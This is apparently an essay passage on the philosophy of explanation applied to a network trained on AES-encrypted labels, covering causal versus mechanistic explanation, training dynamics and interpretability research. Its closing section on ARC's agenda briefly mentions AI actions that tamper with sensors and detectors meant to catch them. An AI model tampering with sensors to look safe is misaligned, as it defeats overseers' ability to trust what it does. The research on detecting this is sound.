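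4. An answer that leaves something equally puzzling explains nothing.
5. Therefore the experimenter has explained nothing.

Step 3 is ambiguous. The sceptic may be wondering why the outputs of F_k look random, why training arrived at weights that reproduce them, or how those weights produce those outputs. The objection has to be tested separately for each question. The relevant arguments from philosophers and biologists are about the moon, kidneys and birds, so applying them to a cipher network is an extrapolation.

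### Why the function's outputs look random

Someone who learns that the labels came from AES may ask why AES produces bits that look like coin flips. Nobody can answer this fully, because nobody has proved that AES is pseudorandom. If step 4 were right, the experimenter's answer would fail for this reason alone.

Step 4 is wrong as a general rule, though. In *What Good Is an Explanation?*, the philosopher Peter Lipton discusses the "why regress", which most children discover when they ask "why?" about every answer. He argues that it is harmless. For example, the same side of the moon always faces the earth because the moon spins once in exactly the time it takes to go around the earth. Why the two periods are equal is a good question but a different one, and the original answer explains something even to a person who can't answer the second question. Lipton favours the view that to explain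 something is to give information about its causes. This view allows for the regress, since a person can know that C caused E without knowing what caused C.

AES is also much less puzzling than the weights, because its designers published every step. With a 128-bit key, AES runs ten rounds. Each round replaces every byte using a fixed table, rearranges the bytes, mixes them in groups of four (except in the last round) and XORs in a round key. The designers can explain the purpose of each step. For instance, the table stops an attacker from finding the key with linear equations, and the mixing helps spread a change in one input bit across the whole block. They can't prove that no efficient attack exists, but explaining why input 40,000 has the label 1 doesn't require that proof.

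The missing proof matters more when a network has learned nothing and predicts fifty-fifty on every row. The natural explanation is that AES is pseudorandom, but people believe this largely because attempts to predict AES have failed, and this training run is one more failed attempt. Lipton calls such explanations self-evidencing and considers them legitimate. For example, the speed at which a galaxy recedes explains its redshift, even though astronomers infer the speed from the redshift. The AES explanation is less circular, since cryptographers have far better evidence that AES is pseudorandom than one failed training run.

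### Why training arrived at weights that fit

The experimenter's answer leaves out training, which comes between the cipher and the finished weights. A sceptic can accept the explanation of the labels and still ask why gradient descent, starting from random weights, ended at weights that reproduce the labels. Rerunning the training would produce the same weights without showing why the training worked.

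A general theory of training might answer this. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that one is starting to emerge, and propose calling it learning mechanics. They point out that researchers know the architecture, the data, the loss and the update rule, and can record every weight at every step. Training is still difficult to explain because these ingredients interact in complicated ways. Among other things, Simon and colleagues want a theory that starts from first principles, makes quantitative predictions that experiments can check, and covers the training process, the internal representations and the final weights together. It would mostly predict aggregate quantities rather than every detail, much as statistical mechanics describes a gas without following each molecule.

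For the cipher network, such a theory would have to predict from the architecture, the training settings and the kind of function whether the network memorises the table, learns the function or learns nothing, and roughly how long this takes. It wouldn't have to predict that a particular weight ends up at 0.0371. Some of this can already be predicted. Cryptography predicts chance performance on held-out rows, and the measured storage capacity of networks suggests how large a network must be to hold the table. But nobody has derived those capacities from a theory, and Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, warn that researchers can predict a property by fitting a curve to past runs without understanding what drives it. Simon and colleagues also expect their theory to break down for many small-scale or specially constructed cases, which might include the cipher network.

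A general theory might also leave out the key, k. Biderman and colleagues observe that researchers who study a phenomenon across many random seeds have implicitly decided that the seed is not part of the explanation. Similarly, a theory that covered every network trained on AES would average over k.

The experimenter's answer has value even without a complete theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* notes that one can explain how something came about by citing a cause, without describing the mechanism that connects it to the effect. A single cause can be enough if it made the difference. Smoking, for example, explains a case of lung cancer even to someone who doesn't know how smoke damages cells.

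Whether F_k made the difference depends on the exact question. Lipton points out that many why-questions contain a contrast. Suppose Smith had syphilis and then developed paresis, a partial paralysis. His syphilis may explain why he has paresis and Jones doesn't, if Jones never had syphilis, but it can't explain why he has paresis and Doe doesn't, if Doe had syphilis too.

A network that has memorised the cipher's table answers 1 for input 40,000 instead of 0 because AES with the key k gives 1 for that input. F_k made the difference here, since with another key the label might have been 0. But F_k made no difference to whether the network got all 65,536 rows right or only half of them, because the network would also have fitted labels from another key, another cipher or coin flips.

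Lipton gives a similar example about foxes and rabbits. In a place full of foxes, the whereabouts of the fox that killed a rabbit don't explain the rabbit's death well, because another fox would probably have killed it anyway. The size of the fox population explains the death better. In the same way, the network's capacity and the training procedure explain the perfect fit better than the cipher does.

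The function explains why a network trained on AES labels does no better than chance on held-out rows, while one trained on the XOR of three input bits can get every row right. Someone with no theory of gradient descent can accept this explanation, although they couldn't have predicted the outcome.

### How the weights produce the labels

The sceptic can still ask how the weights turn an input into a label. Even a complete theory of training might not answer that question, because the answer requires a different kind of explanation.

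In 1984 the philosopher Wesley Salmon distinguished etiological explanations, which describe the causes that led to something, from constitutive explanations, which describe the mechanism underlying it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of an expanding balloon, which has an etiological explanation (its temperature rose) and a constitutive one (the molecules inside now move faster and hit the rubber harder). In *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, Siegel and Craver say one can explain the kidney's ability to regulate the concentration of blood plasma by describing how kidneys evolved and how they develop, or by describing what each part of a kidney does and how the parts fit together. They call these explanations "from before and from within".

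Biologists make a similar distinction, which Ernst Mayr popularised in 1961. A proximate cause of bird migration is the effect of day length on a bird's hormones, and an ultimate cause is the advantage that led migration to evolve. *Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited* (Laland, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011) reports that Mayr thought biologists could have avoided many heated arguments by noticing that one side was discussing proximate causes and the other ultimate causes. The experimenter and the sceptic may be having the same kind of argument.

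Explaining how a network got its weights doesn't explain how those weights work. "The Clock and the Pizza" showed that transformers that learned the same addition table can use different methods. Nor does explaining how the weights work explain where they came from. If a random-number generator happened to produce the exact weights of the memorising network, they would work in the same way, although nobody had trained them on anything.

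The experimenter might reply that the network computes F_k, which is a fact about the network now rather than its history. Any network that reproduces the whole table does compute F_k. But saying so gives only what Siegel and Craver call a phenomenal model, which describes a mechanism's inputs and outputs and leaves out its internal causes. They compare such models to the claim that a sleeping pill works because it has a "dormitive virtue", which only restates that the pill makes people sleep.

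A statement can explain one fact and merely restate another. In a further example from Siegel and Craver, Anna heats a balloon with a hair dryer until it pops. The gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature, helps explain why the balloon popped, but it can't explain why gases expand when heated, because it only describes that they do. Likewise, F_k explains the labels, but "the network computes F_k" only describes what the weights do.

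However, the definition of AES lists steps as well as inputs and outputs, so it specifies both a function and one algorithm for computing it. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, David Marr, a pioneer of the study of vision, distinguished the function a system computes from the algorithm it uses. If an engineer built the network to carry out the AES algorithm, the definition also describes the network's mechanism, once someone has shown which units correspond to which steps. That mapping need not cover every unit, since Siegel and Craver require only that a constitutive explanation give some details of the mechanism. If the network memorised the table instead, nothing inside it corresponds to the steps of AES.

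A constitutive explanation can also be complete without being useful. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that every network has a "straightforward explanation" for each input, a record of every step in the computation. This record is a formal proof that the network gives that output, but it is usually neither concise nor illuminating. If a network uses each of its 131,088 weights once per row, the records for the whole table would contain about 8.6 billion multiplications and additions of weights.

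The objection therefore succeeds when it concerns the mechanism, but then it is no longer about a regress. In a regress, each answer raises a new question. Here the sceptic was asking from the start how the weights work, and the experimenter instead explained where the labels came from.

A system's origin is sometimes hard to separate from its mechanism. Laland and colleagues argue that bird migration suits Mayr's distinction unusually well because migrating birds don't change the seasons. By contrast, peacocks' tails evolve together with peahens' preferences for them, and earthworms change the soil that then influences how earthworms evolve. The cipher network is like migration because the table exists before training starts and the network can't alter it. AlphaZero is more like the earthworms because it learned from games against itself. A full account of its training data would therefore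 have to describe how it chose its moves at each stage.

### The defence of historical explanation

Some researchers, including the machine-learning researcher Naomi Saphra in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), think that people who study networks pay too little attention to how the networks developed during training. Saphra compares this to an old mistake about cuckoos. Europeans believed for centuries that a bird was honoured to find a cuckoo's egg in its nest and fed the chick out of hospitality. It is hard to see that the cuckoo is exploiting the other bird unless you consider how the cuckoo's behaviour evolved. Saphra argues that researchers who look only at a finished network can likewise mistake a pleasing story for a useful analysis. Some of the structures they find may be left over from early training and no longer do anything, like the human tailbone.

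The history of training corrected a mistaken idea about how networks work in the case of selective neurons, units that respond to one particular class of outputs. Researchers once hoped to interpret networks by working out what each of these units represented. Biderman, Saphra and colleagues recount that the units turned out to harm performance, and that later work identified them as a remnant of early training.

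Saphra proposes studying training as a supplement to studying finished networks, by repeating an analysis on several checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved at different stages of training. Saphra accepts that watching training is not enough to establish causes. Biologists who study antibiotic resistance have to expose bacteria to antibiotics, and claims about training may need similar experiments. Some claims about a network don't require knowing its history, just as people knew that eyes see long before anyone knew how eyes evolved.

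Biderman and colleagues go further and consider it more scientific to ask why a model developed a behaviour than why it gave a certain output, partly because an account of training can apply to every model the process produces. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly suggests that how capabilities form may be a more fundamental question than what they are in the finished model. Biderman and colleagues would measure progress by whether researchers can predict a model's properties from its training setup, intervene when training goes wrong, and eventually design training to produce the properties they want. But they treat these abilities only as signs of understanding, and they call a recipe that works but explains nothing an "opaque success".

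These arguments support studying what happens during training, but the name of F_k identifies only where the labels came from. To follow Saphra's advice with the cipher network, an investigator would save checkpoints and find out, for example, whether the network stores rows separately or in groups, and whether units that mattered early later become idle. This could show a lot about how the network came to store its labels. But if F_k is secure, training on coin flips would have looked the same, so naming the cipher would add nothing to that history.

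### Christiano's worry about his own plan

In 2022, Christiano considered a similar objection to ARC's work. At the time, ARC planned to define explanations formally, find explanations for important model behaviours, and check whether a particular instance of a behaviour happened for the reason given. Christiano expected progress on the definition and the checking, but had no simple argument that finding explanations would be feasible. He acknowledged that a sceptic could accuse ARC of a "shell game" that hides the whole difficulty of alignment inside "finding explanations".

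His main reply was that if ARC manages to formalise and use explanations, finding them becomes a well-posed search problem. Alignment is usually seen as difficult partly because nobody can define what they want, so reducing alignment to a precise problem would be progress even if the search turned out to be intractable. A precise problem would also give interpretability researchers a clear goal and a way to measure whether they were reaching it.

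Christiano added that an intractable search might be a sign of a deeper problem. ARC also needs an efficient way to train a detector to distinguish actions that keep people safe from those that only tamper with the sensors. He considers this closely related to finding explanations. If no such method exists, even perfectly labelled examples would not be enough to train the detector.

ARC has only partly met the condition in Christiano's reply. Outperforming sampling is a more concrete goal than ARC's earlier goals, but "mechanistic" still has no formal definition. Finding explanations also remains the central task. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes the group's agenda as building techniques to find mechanistic explanations and then using them to detect and correct misalignment.

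An experimenter who cites F_k can use part of this reply, because naming a function can make a vague question precise. Suppose an engineer builds a network that takes full 128-bit inputs. To ask why its answers are right, the engineer has to specify the right answers, and nobody could list 2^128 labels. Naming F_k specifies them all, so the engineer can now try to show from the weights that the network agrees with AES under the key k on every input. In the running example, naming F_k helps much less, because the table already specifies all the right answers.

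However, Christiano's reply also requires a way to check proposed explanations, and naming F_k doesn't provide one. Anyone with the key can run the cipher to check an output, but a network that stores the table would pass this test as easily as one that runs AES.

Naming F_k may still help someone search for an explanation. Lipton describes a fire caused by decayed insulation, which an accident report mentions on page 17. Saying that the fire happened because of "the event reported on page 17" doesn't explain it, but the listener learns where to look. Naming a cipher can help in the same way if an engineer built the network to run it, much as identifying MD5 helped the student who solved Jane Street's puzzle. If the network has memorised the table instead, someone given the cipher's name would look for an algorithm that the network doesn't run.
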